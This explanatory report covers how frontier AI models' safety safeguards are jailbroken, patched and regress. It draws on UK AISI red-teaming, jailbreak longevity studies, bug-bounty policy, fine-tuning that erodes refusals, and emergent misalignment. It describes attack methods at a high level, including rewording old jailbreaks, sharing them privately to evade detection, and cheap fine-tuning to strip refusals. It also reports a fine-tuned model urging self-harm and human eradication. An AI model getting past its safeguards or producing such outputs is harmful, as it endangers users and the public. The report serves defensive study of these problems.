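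Progress was uneven across types of misuse and across companies. On a single model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. More capable models were only slightly more robust. In data from a competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, scores on a capability test explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes the improvement to deliberate investment in classifiers and robustness training. That supports the idea that defensive work is effective, but it also means that a company can strengthen the area it is working on and leave the others largely unchanged.

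UK AISI had still broken every model it had tried. Davies said his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders improved, and he thought the field was "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

Anthropic's January 2026 result is the most encouraging for defenders because its testers were looking for new attacks and found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours. That would be almost impossible if exploits were as easy to find as they had been for the first model in Davies's comparison. But UK AISI's stronger attack method followed within weeks, so the result may be better evidence about the testers and tools Anthropic had at the time than about later attackers.

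Three months later, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including tasks that took the model many steps. This matters because GPT-5.5 has some ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that, in a separate UK AISI test, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on an undefended company network in two of ten attempts.

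According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), UK AISI broke an earlier version of the model's safeguards in six hours, and OpenAI responded with several updates. UK AISI could not check whether the final version worked, because the copy it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model anyway. It reported that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside testing campaigns, but those were different attacks. The system card therefore doesn't show whether the same testers could have broken the final version just as quickly.

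UK AISI tested OpenAI's fixes for GPT-5.6 in several rounds before the July launch. According to OpenAI, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public hacking tests.

UK AISI's result is compatible with the 0% success rate that OpenAI reported for its own best universal jailbreak after mitigations, because OpenAI had closed an attack it knew about and UK AISI was finding others. Anybody who saw only the 0% would have badly overestimated how hard the system was to break.

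The evidence for Astra is more mixed. OpenAI's automated searches for new techniques found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI mitigated them and is still testing the mitigations against adapted attacks. Four private organisations also tested Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, an attack had to unlock forbidden help, and OpenAI also considered how much of the model's ability it preserved. The equivalent teams had reported findings in GPT-5.6, all of which OpenAI says it mitigated before launch. The absence of qualifying jailbreaks in Astra may mean new exploits are becoming harder to find, but it is weaker evidence of this because OpenAI screened findings differently for the two models.

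In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the counterpart of Fable 5.1, without submitting it to UK AISI. This was the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Other outside firms tested Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak, but a result from UK AISI would have been easier to compare with earlier ones, because the institute has tested several generations of models and has a long record of breaking them.

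### Why some testers succeed in hours and others never do

A tester who fails to break a safeguard in 1,000 hours and another who succeeds in six may both be reporting accurately, because they may have had different information about it. UK AISI's staff could read the monitoring model's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's rules for GPT-5.6, and could see the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. An outside attacker sees only that the system has blocked a request, and has to guess why. The extra information lets a tester find the weak part of a defence and work on it directly.

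This makes UK AISI's times a poor estimate of how long a criminal would need. They are still useful to the company, because outsiders may eventually find a weakness that an insider finds in six hours. Unlike a small team, outsiders are numerous and can keep trying for months after launch, and only one of them has to succeed and share the technique. Total hours of testing can be misleading, though, because a thousand people who each spend an hour on familiar tricks will probably learn less than one expert who spends a few weeks on a new method.

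In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI compared four models under identical conditions to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but getting past those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

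FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol can be reconciled with UK AISI's. UK AISI had inside information and attacked versions that OpenAI was still fixing, whereas FAR.AI published its results after launch. Together, the results suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards would stop an attacker with a modest budget but not a determined expert with good information. That protection is meaningful because there are many more people in the first group, but it reduces total risk less when those people can get adequate help from a less protected model for a few hundred dollars.

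### Does the supply of exploits run down?

Repeated patching ought to work if there is a limited supply of exploits and each patch uses some of it up. A simple model shows what this depends on. Suppose a system has *N* exploits. Each patch closes *k* of them, because a good fix stops relatives of the reported attack too. Each patch also opens *m* new ones, because a change to the system can create weaknesses that weren't there before. After *n* patches, the number left is:

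*N* − *n*(*k* − *m*)

The last column of the table shows how much longer, on average, an attacker searching at random would need to find an exploit in a system with 1,000 exploits after the company makes 50 patches.

| Closed per patch (*k*) | Opened per patch (*m*) | Exploits left | Reduction | Average search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 950 | 5% | 1.05 times as long |
| 15 | 0 | 250 | 75% | 4 times as long |
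| 15 | 5 | 500 | 50% | Twice as long |

In the first row, the company fixes only the exact exploit in each report, and 50 patches achieve almost nothing. In the second, each fix covers a whole family of attacks. The 2024 researchers aimed for this, and their results suggest that a well-made patch can close far more than one exploit. In the third, the fixes are the same, but each adds five new exploits, which cancels a third of the gain. If *m* equalled *k*, patching would never reduce the total, and if *m* were larger, each patch would increase it.

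A company would have to close nearly all of a model's exploits to slow attackers down substantially. If it removed three quarters of them, an attacker who used to need 10 minutes to find one would still need only 40. To raise the time from 10 minutes to seven hours in this way, patches would have to remove nearly 98% of the exploits. UK AISI's figures don't show that patches removed that many, because the first of the two attacks was already public. But they do show why a count of closed exploits would be a poor measure of safety, even if somebody could produce one.

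Nobody knows *N*, and it may not be a meaningful number for a language model. People can word the same request in endless ways, so the total depends on which prompts count as one exploit. A company that counts every wording separately can report thousands of closed exploits after blocking a single technique.

The formula also assumes that the fiftieth patch closes as many exploits as the first, but later patches will often overlap with earlier ones. If each patch instead closed 1.5% of the remaining exploits, which is 15 at the start, 50 patches would leave about 470 exploits instead of 250. If each patch also opened five new ones, about 650 would remain after 50 patches. The total would never fall below about 333, because at that level each patch would open as many exploits as it closed.

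A count also ignores differences between exploits. People usually find the easiest ones first, so early patches may lengthen the search by more than the table suggests. But a company could close hundreds of exploits that reveal nothing dangerous and miss one that gives useful help with a weapon. The model also leaves out attackers, who may find exploits faster if they get better tools, even as fewer remain. OpenAI has already automated a search for jailbreaks. Finally, the model treats a closed exploit as gone, although training can sometimes teach a system to hide a failure.

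In repeated tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, the next exploit seems to have become harder to develop after each round, as one would expect if *k* was much larger than *m* or if testers found the easiest exploits first. But in later rounds of testing GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards, UK AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks within hours. Either the supply of exploits was very large or OpenAI's fixes were too narrow to reduce it much.

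The difference may arise because the dangerous part of biology is easier to isolate. Davies describes it as a narrow category, and companies have concentrated on it for longer. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often need the same help, so a company can't block the whole area without blocking many legitimate users. The safeguard has to make finer distinctions, which leaves more ways to get past it. This is only a guess, because the rounds also differed in the model, the length of testing and UK AISI's methods.

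A better test would have the same people attack each version with the same access and budget, and would record how long they took to find the first new universal jailbreak. It would also record how many flags they set off, since a real attacker would find it harder to finish a search that gets their account banned. If both numbers rose with each round, that would be good evidence that patches were reducing the supply of exploits, or at least removing the easy ones. The published accounts of GPT-5.6 don't include either number for each round.

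### The same argument in software

Computer security researchers had a similar debate twenty years earlier, about whether finding and fixing bugs makes software safer. In 2005 Eric Rescorla examined records of reported vulnerabilities to see whether the rate of discovery fell as a program aged, as it should if the program was running out of them. He found little sign of a decline, even though he chose assumptions that favoured bug-finding where he could. His data were rough, but they suggested that programs had so many vulnerabilities that years of fixes hardly reduced the number.

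In 2006, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter looked more closely at a single system and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They studied seven and a half years and fifteen versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for checking their code carefully. They traced each reported vulnerability to the version that introduced it, to separate flaws in the old code from flaws added later. People found fewer flaws in the old code over time, and the decline was statistically significant.

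It was also slow, and at least 2.6 years passed before people had reported half of the old code's vulnerabilities. The old code still accounted for 62% of all vulnerabilities reported during the study. About 61% of the code in the latest version was unchanged since before the study began, so people had plenty of time to examine it.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Rescorla studied whether vulnerabilities ran out across many programs, with limited information about when each flaw had entered the code, while Ozment and Schechter followed one stable body of code for years. Their result suggests that repeated fixes reduce the supply of vulnerabilities when the system being repaired stays mostly the same and the fixes add few new flaws. In the model above, *m* has to stay small for a long time.

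AI companies rarely wait that long to replace a model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 eleven weeks later and GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after that. Each release changes weights throughout the model and usually changes the safeguards around it too. This is more like rewriting much of an operating system every few months than maintaining OpenBSD's old code. A new model may have weaknesses that its predecessor didn't, and testers have only weeks to find them before the next release.

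A company can carry over its collection of past attacks from one model to the next. It can train the new model on them, use them to generate more examples, and keep them in a regression suite. Astra's resistance to old jailbreaks suggests that this works well, so a new release doesn't have to bring back every exploit the company has closed. But the collection contains only attacks that people have already found and the variants the company can generate from them, so it helps much less with weaknesses that first appear in the new model.

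Rescorla's work raises another problem, which applies to AI models even if they have a huge number of exploits. A defender and an attacker who search separately will then seldom find the same one. Suppose a system has 1,000 equally easy exploits and the company finds and closes 50 of them, one at a time. Without those patches, an attacker searching independently would have had only a 5% chance of finding one of those 50. The other 95% of the time, the company's work makes no difference to that attacker.

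Once somebody publishes an exploit, a patch that closes only that exploit can be very valuable, even if it hardly affects the total supply of exploits. Attackers no longer have to search, and many of them will try the published technique, so the patch can stop most of them at once if it arrives before they have made much use of it.

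## Can a fix arrive before a disclosed exploit is used?

In ordinary software, fixes often arrive too late because attackers use many flaws before the vendor releases a patch, and customers then take weeks to install it. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can protect everyone who uses the current version with one update. But developers publish almost nothing about how quickly they fix jailbreaks, and their updates don't reach copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

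When disclosure goes well, a researcher discovers a flaw, reports it privately and gives the vendor time to write a fix before the flaw is made public. Attackers who learn of the flaw from the disclosure first try to exploit it while customers are still installing the fix. The race between the fix and the exploit ends when the last affected customer has installed the fix.

Researchers commonly give the vendor 90 days before publishing the details of a flaw, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten years of public vulnerability records. The arrangement assumes that nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. *SoK* cites one estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities each year, which would put the risk over 90 days at about 1.4%. The figure may now be higher, because AI systems can find vulnerabilities without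 human help.

The exposure window runs from the first attack until the fix protects everyone affected. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw on day 0 and reports it on day 3. The vendor releases a patch and publishes the details on day 30, attackers first use the flaw on day 34, and the last customer installs the patch on day 90. The exposure window is 56 days. If attackers had started using the flaw ten days before the researcher found it, the window would be 100 days. The vendor would look equally fast in both cases, because it took 27 days from report to patch.

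Releasing a patch sooner doesn't always shorten the window. If the vendor had released the patch 20 days sooner, on day 10, and every later step had moved up by the same amount, the first window would still be 56 days, because attackers learned of the flaw from the release. Only faster installation would shorten it. In the second case, the earlier release would cut the window from 100 days to 80.

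### How fast attackers and customers move

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures the time between a patch and the first known attack. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in 2025 the first attack came about seven days before the patch on average. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the average as 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024.

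A negative average shows that attackers used some flaws well before the patch, but not how many. If attackers first used nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the average would also be minus seven days, even though the patch came first nine times out of ten. Mandiant's counts are more informative. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) reports that in 2023 attackers used 97 of 138 exploited flaws before a patch was available. The average that year was still five days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. An attack that precedes the patch doesn't necessarily precede public disclosure, because people sometimes publish a flaw while the vendor is still working on the patch.

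The security company Rapid7 measures the time from a flaw's publication until the US cybersecurity agency CISA adds the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. The median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025, and the mean from 61.0 to 28.5, according to Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026). The first attack usually comes before the listing, since CISA needs evidence of an attack to list a flaw. The 2025 figures may rise a little as CISA lists flaws that attackers were slow to use.

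Rapid7's figures cover only severe flaws that ended up on the list. Rapid7 counted confirmed attacks on 146 of the roughly 18,100 severe flaws published in 2025, or 0.8%. For the other 99.2%, the patch may well have come first, or attackers may never have targeted the flaw. But the 146 were twice as many as the year before, and customers can't easily tell in advance which flaws attackers will choose.

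Verizon's 2026 breach report looks at how customers patch, and covers November 2024 to October 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that about 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon blames the growing number of flaws, which makes it harder for organisations to decide what to patch first.

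Qualys, a security company that supplied data to Verizon, reports a much lower figure. The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it had stayed at nine days, according to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026). Qualys counts each instance of a flaw separately, which probably explains most of the difference. An organisation with the same flaw on 100 machines could fix a typical machine in nine days and still take 43 to fix the last one, which may be the only one an attacker needs.

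| Source | Figure | What it measures | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, in Kutscher | Mean of about −7 days | Patch release to first known attack | Flaws that attackers used |
| Rapid7 | Median of 5 days | Publication to listing by CISA | Severe flaws published in 2025 and later listed |
| Verizon, in Help Net Security | Median of 43 days | Time to patch a flaw fully | Flaws at about 13,000 organisations |
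| Qualys, in Abbasi | Median of 9 days | Detection to closure | Single instances of flaws on CISA's list |

Together, these figures suggest that attackers who want to use a particular flaw can often exploit it before the patch or soon after, while many customers take weeks to finish patching. The figures can't be combined to calculate how long a typical organisation stays exposed. Subtracting Rapid7's five days from Verizon's 43 gives 38 days, but the five days end with a government listing rather than an attack, and the two companies studied different sets of flaws. Mandiant's figure can't be added to the calculation because it starts from the patch and is a mean, which a few very early attacks can pull down.

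Sources agree less about whether AI has already made attackers faster. Verizon (2026) says attackers are using AI to shrink the time defenders have from months to hours, although its data predate the latest frontier models. Lbath and colleagues looked for this change in more than 300,000 public vulnerability records and the timelines of about 1,400 coordinated disclosures. They found no noticeable shift so far in the time from report to fix or from disclosure to attack. Their records go further back and cover far more flaws than Rapid7's comparison of two years, so they are better evidence of the overall trend.

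The number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, and a growing share were rated high or critical, Lbath and colleagues found. Customers were already falling behind before then. Over four years, the number of instances of CISA-listed flaws in Qualys's data rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million, and the number still open after four weeks rose from 31 million to 184 million. Abbasi concludes that organisations need automated patching. Qualys has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the figures do suggest that patching at the same speed is no longer enough.

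### How a patch gives the flaw away

Attackers can compare patched software with the old code to see roughly where the flaw was, and a skilled attacker can work back from the changes to an exploit. The patch protects machines that have it but leaves the others in more danger than before, because more people know how to attack them. Anthropic says attackers can sometimes build exploits from a public vulnerability report or a security patch, and cites this as a reason for blocking Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically.

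According to Help Net Security, at least two groups were using a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server before the patch came out in late July 2025, and three more used it afterwards. The later groups may have learned of the flaw from the patch, the publicity or other attackers. The patch was too late for the first victims but could still protect customers who installed it before the later groups attacked them.

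AI companies warn that exploits could soon follow fixes within hours, because a model can quickly compare the software before and after a fix. If that happens, slow installation will become much more dangerous. In large organisations, a patch for software on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines, according to research cited by Lbath and colleagues. Even prompt installation can leave a machine exposed, since about 7% of the 4,080 security fixes in another study they cite did not completely remove the flaw.

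### What changes with a hosted model

A hosted model runs on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can protect all its users at once. In the example above, everyone would be safe on day 30, with no exposure window for attackers who learned of the flaw from the release. Criminals who had started ten days before the researcher would still have had 40 days, and a patch 20 days sooner would have halved that. The developer's speed therefore matters more than it does for installed software, where customers add their own delay.

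Attackers also learn less from the patch. They can't compare the old weights with the new ones, because the developer doesn't release either. But they can send old prompts to the updated model and see which ones it refuses.

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) took jailbreak prompts from the largest families shared online and tested them on three versions of GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. The average attack success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version.

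The researchers then attached some of the failed prompts to harmless questions, and the November version refused even to add 1 and 1. They inferred that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks, whatever the user was asking for. When they slightly reworded the jailbreaks, the average success rate rose to as much as 38.8%, and they typically needed fewer than ten tries to beat the original rate.

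Attackers who probe a hosted model can therefore learn that an old jailbreak needs new wording. But probing doesn't usually give an exploit to someone who never had one, whereas a software patch can. This favours the developer, especially if its patch covers the whole family of attacks and leaves no similar wording that works.

The GPT-3.5 percentages overstate the danger of the jailbreaks. The forbidden questions included requests for legal advice and political campaign material, and the March version answered 41% of all the questions without a jailbreak. The change between versions is more informative than the percentages.

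### How long jailbreaks last

OpenAI's June 2023 update barely affected the jailbreak prompts, but most had stopped working by the November version, so the fix came at some point in the 146 days between the two. The original "Do Anything Now" prompt and its close variants circulated for 276 days, from January to October. One of the five most effective prompts Shen and colleagues found had been online for more than 240 days, though nobody tested whether it worked on every one of those days.

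Some jailbreaks spread quietly before developers had much chance of seeing them. Prompts from one family took 142 days to get from Discord, a chat platform with private groups, to the public forum Reddit. To avoid detection, the people sharing them had asked others not to post them publicly. A developer that patched such a jailbreak on the day it reached Reddit would have responded quickly to the public post, but its model would already have been exposed for nearly five months.

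Developers can respond faster if they rely on classifiers. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out that retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, so its built-in refusals are often months behind the latest jailbreaks. They used 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023 to test how often a separate classifier would need updating. A classifier trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

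The researchers then retrained the classifier every week, using its own judgements of the new prompts as training labels, so nobody had to label them by hand. With the threshold set to block one harmless request in 1,000, weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. This works when jailbreaks change gradually, because the classifier still recognises most of the new versions. If it mistakes a new kind of attack for a harmless request, retraining reinforces the mistake.

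Piet and colleagues built a second detector to catch new kinds of attack. It combines a suspected jailbreak with other requests that a model should refuse, and checks whether the model now answers them. The detector found some attacks that the classifier had missed, but it blocked too many harmless requests to run unsupervised. The researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts, who could start work on a fix without waiting for an outside report.

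These results suggest that a weekly update could keep up with the public jailbreaks of 2023. They are weaker evidence about a determined attacker today, because the researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the classifier or adapt to it.

Only scattered figures are available for current models, such as one business day for the ChatGPT Agent flaws and a little under three weeks for the new Fable 5 classifier. Neither is a good guide to the usual time, because the first fix was mostly ordinary software work and the second came during a government shutdown. Developers do not publish regular statistics on how long they take to fix jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that neither the public nor policymakers can see how quickly developers respond.

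### Copies that a patch doesn't reach

A developer can fix its current model for everyone and still leave older versions unprotected. Many developers sell access to dated versions so that a customer's product doesn't change unexpectedly. A product that stayed on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 would not have received the protection OpenAI added in November. The developer can put a new classifier in front of its older models or stop offering them, but it has to remember to do so, and each additional version needs its own tests.

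Open-weight models are harder to fix because anyone can download the weights and run them on their own computer. The developer can publish a safer version but can't withdraw the old one, and a classifier on the developer's servers doesn't protect copies running elsewhere. Those copies may stay vulnerable to the exploit indefinitely.

Jailbreak fixes also differ from software patches in who wants them. Most people running an out-of-date program are potential victims, who would usually want the patch. With a jailbreak, the person running the model is the attacker, who will choose a copy without the fix. Prompt injection is closer to the software case. A firm that uses an open-weight model to read its email wants protection from hidden instructions, so it has good reason to install a safer version once it hears of one.

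Jailbreaks can also work on models they were not written for. Shen and colleagues tried their ChatGPT jailbreaks on three small open models, ChatGLM, Vicuna and Dolly, and the best prompt for each succeeded at least 94% of the time. Dolly answered 86% of the forbidden questions even without a jailbreak. An attacker who wanted only what those models could provide had little reason to look for a new ChatGPT jailbreak after OpenAI's November fix.

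The risk from an unpatched copy depends on what it can do. An old or weak model may be useless to an attacker, in which case fixing the strongest hosted model removes most of the risk. But open models have been catching up quickly in some areas. By October 2025, AI agents could find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention. Open-weight models matched them at finding and confirming vulnerabilities within months, according to Lbath and colleagues. For those two tasks, blocking a jailbreak on a hosted model may only delay attackers until a capable open model appears. That delay still helps if defenders use it to fix the vulnerabilities attackers would otherwise find.

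### Why reports arrive late or not at all

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes that reward researchers for finding jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a researcher has to be accepted, sign a confidentiality agreement and submit the finding to a company that won't show how it grades severity. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent.

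Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks. Anyone can report one for Fable 5 through a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, without signing a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, but researchers can also report the jailbreak to other developers, and can publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic set up this channel because of outside pressure after the Fable 5 shutdown, since biological and chemical jailbreaks, which Anthropic is less open about, can be just as serious.

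Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or have no such programme. Google directs people to the feedback tools in its products. A user can mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a legal complaint form, but neither option has a place to describe the technique behind the answer. Google warns on the form that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. These tools may help Google find bad answers, but they are a poor way to report a universal jailbreak, because an answer is only one of many that the exploit could produce.

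Google argues that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute. The argument is weak for known families of attacks, given the 2024 rapid response results, but stronger for the underlying weakness, since UK AISI kept finding new universal jailbreaks after OpenAI had fixed earlier ones. Anthropic also allows for slow fixes in its draft severity scale, under which it can raise the rating of a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental ability and will take a long time to patch. But a slow fix isn't a good reason to refuse reports. Early notice is even more valuable when a lasting fix will take months, because the developer can watch for the attack or restrict access in the meantime.

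Confidentiality matters because anyone can use a working jailbreak that a researcher publishes before the developer has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but object that the present agreements last indefinitely and may prevent a researcher from warning other companies whose models have the same weakness. A developer could then fix its own model while the jailbreak still worked on other companies' models.

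One proposal is to keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let researchers describe their findings in general terms once there is a fix or a deadline has passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. This would suit AI models better than the software custom of publishing everything after 90 days, because a full prompt might still work on downloaded models long after the hosted ones were safe.

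The authors have experienced this problem themselves. Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply from SpaceXAI. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. His contacts get developers to listen to his team, but they still dispute how serious its findings are and decide alone when to update their safeguards. The authors also suggest that some companies avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help somebody sue them. This is plausible, but they don't show that it explains any particular company's failure to respond.

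For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected developer at once. Developers would have a limited time to respond before disclosure. The organisation would also publish how often jailbreaks occur, how serious they are and how long each model's developer takes to fix them. The fix time would need a clear definition to be useful. A developer that measured from confirming a report to patching its newest model could publish a short fix time while attackers were still using the exploit on an older one.

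The model for such an organisation is CERT/CC, which has coordinated software vulnerability reports between researchers and vendors since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and several other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. Researchers can use it to report a jailbreak when the developer has no suitable channel. The project is at an early stage, and CERT/CC can coordinate a fix only if the developer chooses to take part.

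## Why can fixing one behaviour in a model damage others?

Retraining a model to close an exploit can also change unrelated answers, because the same weights produce all of the model's answers. Developers can limit this damage only if they look for it.

### How training on one task disturbs another

To make a model refuse a particular jailbreak, a developer can collect examples of it and pair each one with a refusal. For each example, the training software calculates an error, which is high when the model gives the refusal a low probability. It then works out how quickly the error would rise or fall if each weight were increased slightly. The list of these rates, one for each weight, is called the gradient. The software moves every weight a small distance in whichever direction lowers the error, then repeats the process with more examples.

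The error is measured only on the examples in the training set. If a weight that affects the jailbreak also affects how the model answers chemistry homework, the software will still change it, even if those answers get worse. Researchers call this conflict over shared weights "interference". When new training makes a model lose something it had already learned, they call it "catastrophic forgetting".

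An invented model with only two weights is enough to show the conflict. Suppose the gradient of the jailbreak error is (2, 1) and the gradient of the homework error is (−1, 1). Raising the first weight would increase the jailbreak error but reduce the homework error, so the two tasks need opposite changes to it. Both tasks need the second weight to go down. If the software takes a small step of size *η* to reduce the jailbreak error, the two errors change by about:

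- Jailbreak: −*η* × (2 × 2 + 1 × 1) = −5*η*
- Homework: −*η* × (2 × (−1) + 1 × 1) = +*η*

With *η* at 0.1, the jailbreak error falls by 0.5 and the homework error rises by 0.1. The sum in the second pair of brackets, −1, is the dot product of the two gradients. A negative dot product means the gradients point in partly opposing directions, so training on one task raises the error on the other. If it were positive, the patch would reduce the homework error too.

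The developer can reduce the conflict by training on both kinds of example together. The software then follows the sum of the two gradients, (1, 2). With the same step size, the jailbreak error falls by 0.4 and the homework error by 0.1. The patch is slightly weaker, but it no longer harms the homework answers. This works only for behaviours that the developer thinks to include, and a real model has billions of weights and more behaviours than anyone could list.

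### Counting what an update breaks

An average score can hide this kind of damage. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 safety tests on two versions of a model. The old version passes 900 and the new one passes 930, which looks like a clear improvement. But the individual results might be:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 860 | 40 |
| **Old version fails** | 70 | 30 |

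The update fixed 70 failures and caused 40 new ones. The share of all tests that the old version passed and the new one fails is usually called the *negative flip rate*, following *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a study of image recognition. Here it is 40 out of 1,000, or 4%. The two pass rates alone would fit any number of negative flips from 0 to 70, so the developer has to compare the versions test by test to count them.

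Researchers divide by different numbers. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the tests the old version passed, which gives 40 out of 900, or 4.4%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds a measure called negative flip impact, the share of the tests the new version fails that the old version passed. In the example, this is 40 out of 70, or 57%. More than half of the remaining failures are new, which is hard to guess from a pass rate of 93%.

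All these measures count every test equally, although one of the 40 could be a rude reply and another instructions for a weapon. They also miss some changes, as *MUSCLE* (2024) points out: a model may replace one wrong answer with another, or write a slightly worse summary that nobody would mark as a failure.

Chance can inflate the count as well. If a model passes a test 90% of the time, it has a 9% chance of passing on one run and failing on the next without any update. Sheng and Lu avoid this by making each model always choose its most probable next word. A developer that tests with ordinary settings should run the old version twice to see how many results change by chance.

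Real updates often cause negative flips, where the new version gets something wrong that the old one got right. Sheng and Lu studied five updates within families of open-weight models. The updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points, but in a small set of programming problems, each new version failed at least 8% of the ones its predecessor had solved. In one update to the Chinese model Qwen, the new version chose the howler monkey as the loudest animal on Earth, although the old version had correctly chosen the blue whale.

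Developers can't reliably predict which answers will flip. On multiple-choice questions, flips were concentrated among the questions the old model had been unsure about. Uncertainty was a weaker predictor in mathematics and weaker still in programming, so a developer that retested only the questions the old model was unsure about would miss many regressions. But these results come from full releases, and a small patch may cause far fewer flips.

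Developers also can't retest just the affected component, as engineers often can with ordinary software. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), the first study of negative flips in language tasks, points out that a neural network doesn't divide into separate functions.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Later training can damage a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions across 11 categories and had GPT-4 rate how harmful the answers were. Both models had become less safe, although nothing in the training data was meant to have that effect.

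The damage was smaller than when the researchers deliberately used harmful examples. Training on just ten of those made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer nearly any harmful request, and it cost less than $0.20. Qi and colleagues suggest that the harmless data may have caused catastrophic forgetting of the models' safety training. Examples that always show the model helping may also teach it to help with everything.

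In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (October 2026), Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested what can happen when a developer makes several such updates in a row. They trained two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, in all six possible orders on three harmless tasks: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. After training, they gave the models 240 plainly worded harmful requests, without any jailbreak.

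Both models had become more willing to comply with any order. On average, the attack success rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. A developer who checked only the tasks it was training for could have missed this, because the models got better at those.

The effect of each task depended on what had come before it. The science questions raised Llama's attack success rate to only 10.4% when they came first, but the rate ended at an average of 47.7% when they came last. Testing an update on its own may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on a model that has already had several others.

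These models are small, and the researchers deliberately left out the safety examples that a careful developer would include in later training, so the percentages are a poor guide to what happens in a frontier model. But they show that a developer can't assume safety training will survive further training on another task, even a harmless one.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change behaviour far outside its subject. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

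The share of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it was about 20% on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. The model had learned to write the code in both cases, so the code itself can't have been the whole cause.

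One explanation for emergent misalignment is that the model infers from its training examples what kind of person wrote them. Someone who slips security flaws into other people's code probably has other bad intentions, so the model starts to answer everything as that sort of person would. Another explanation is that the same weights affect many behaviours, so the changes that make the model write insecure code also alter its other behaviour.

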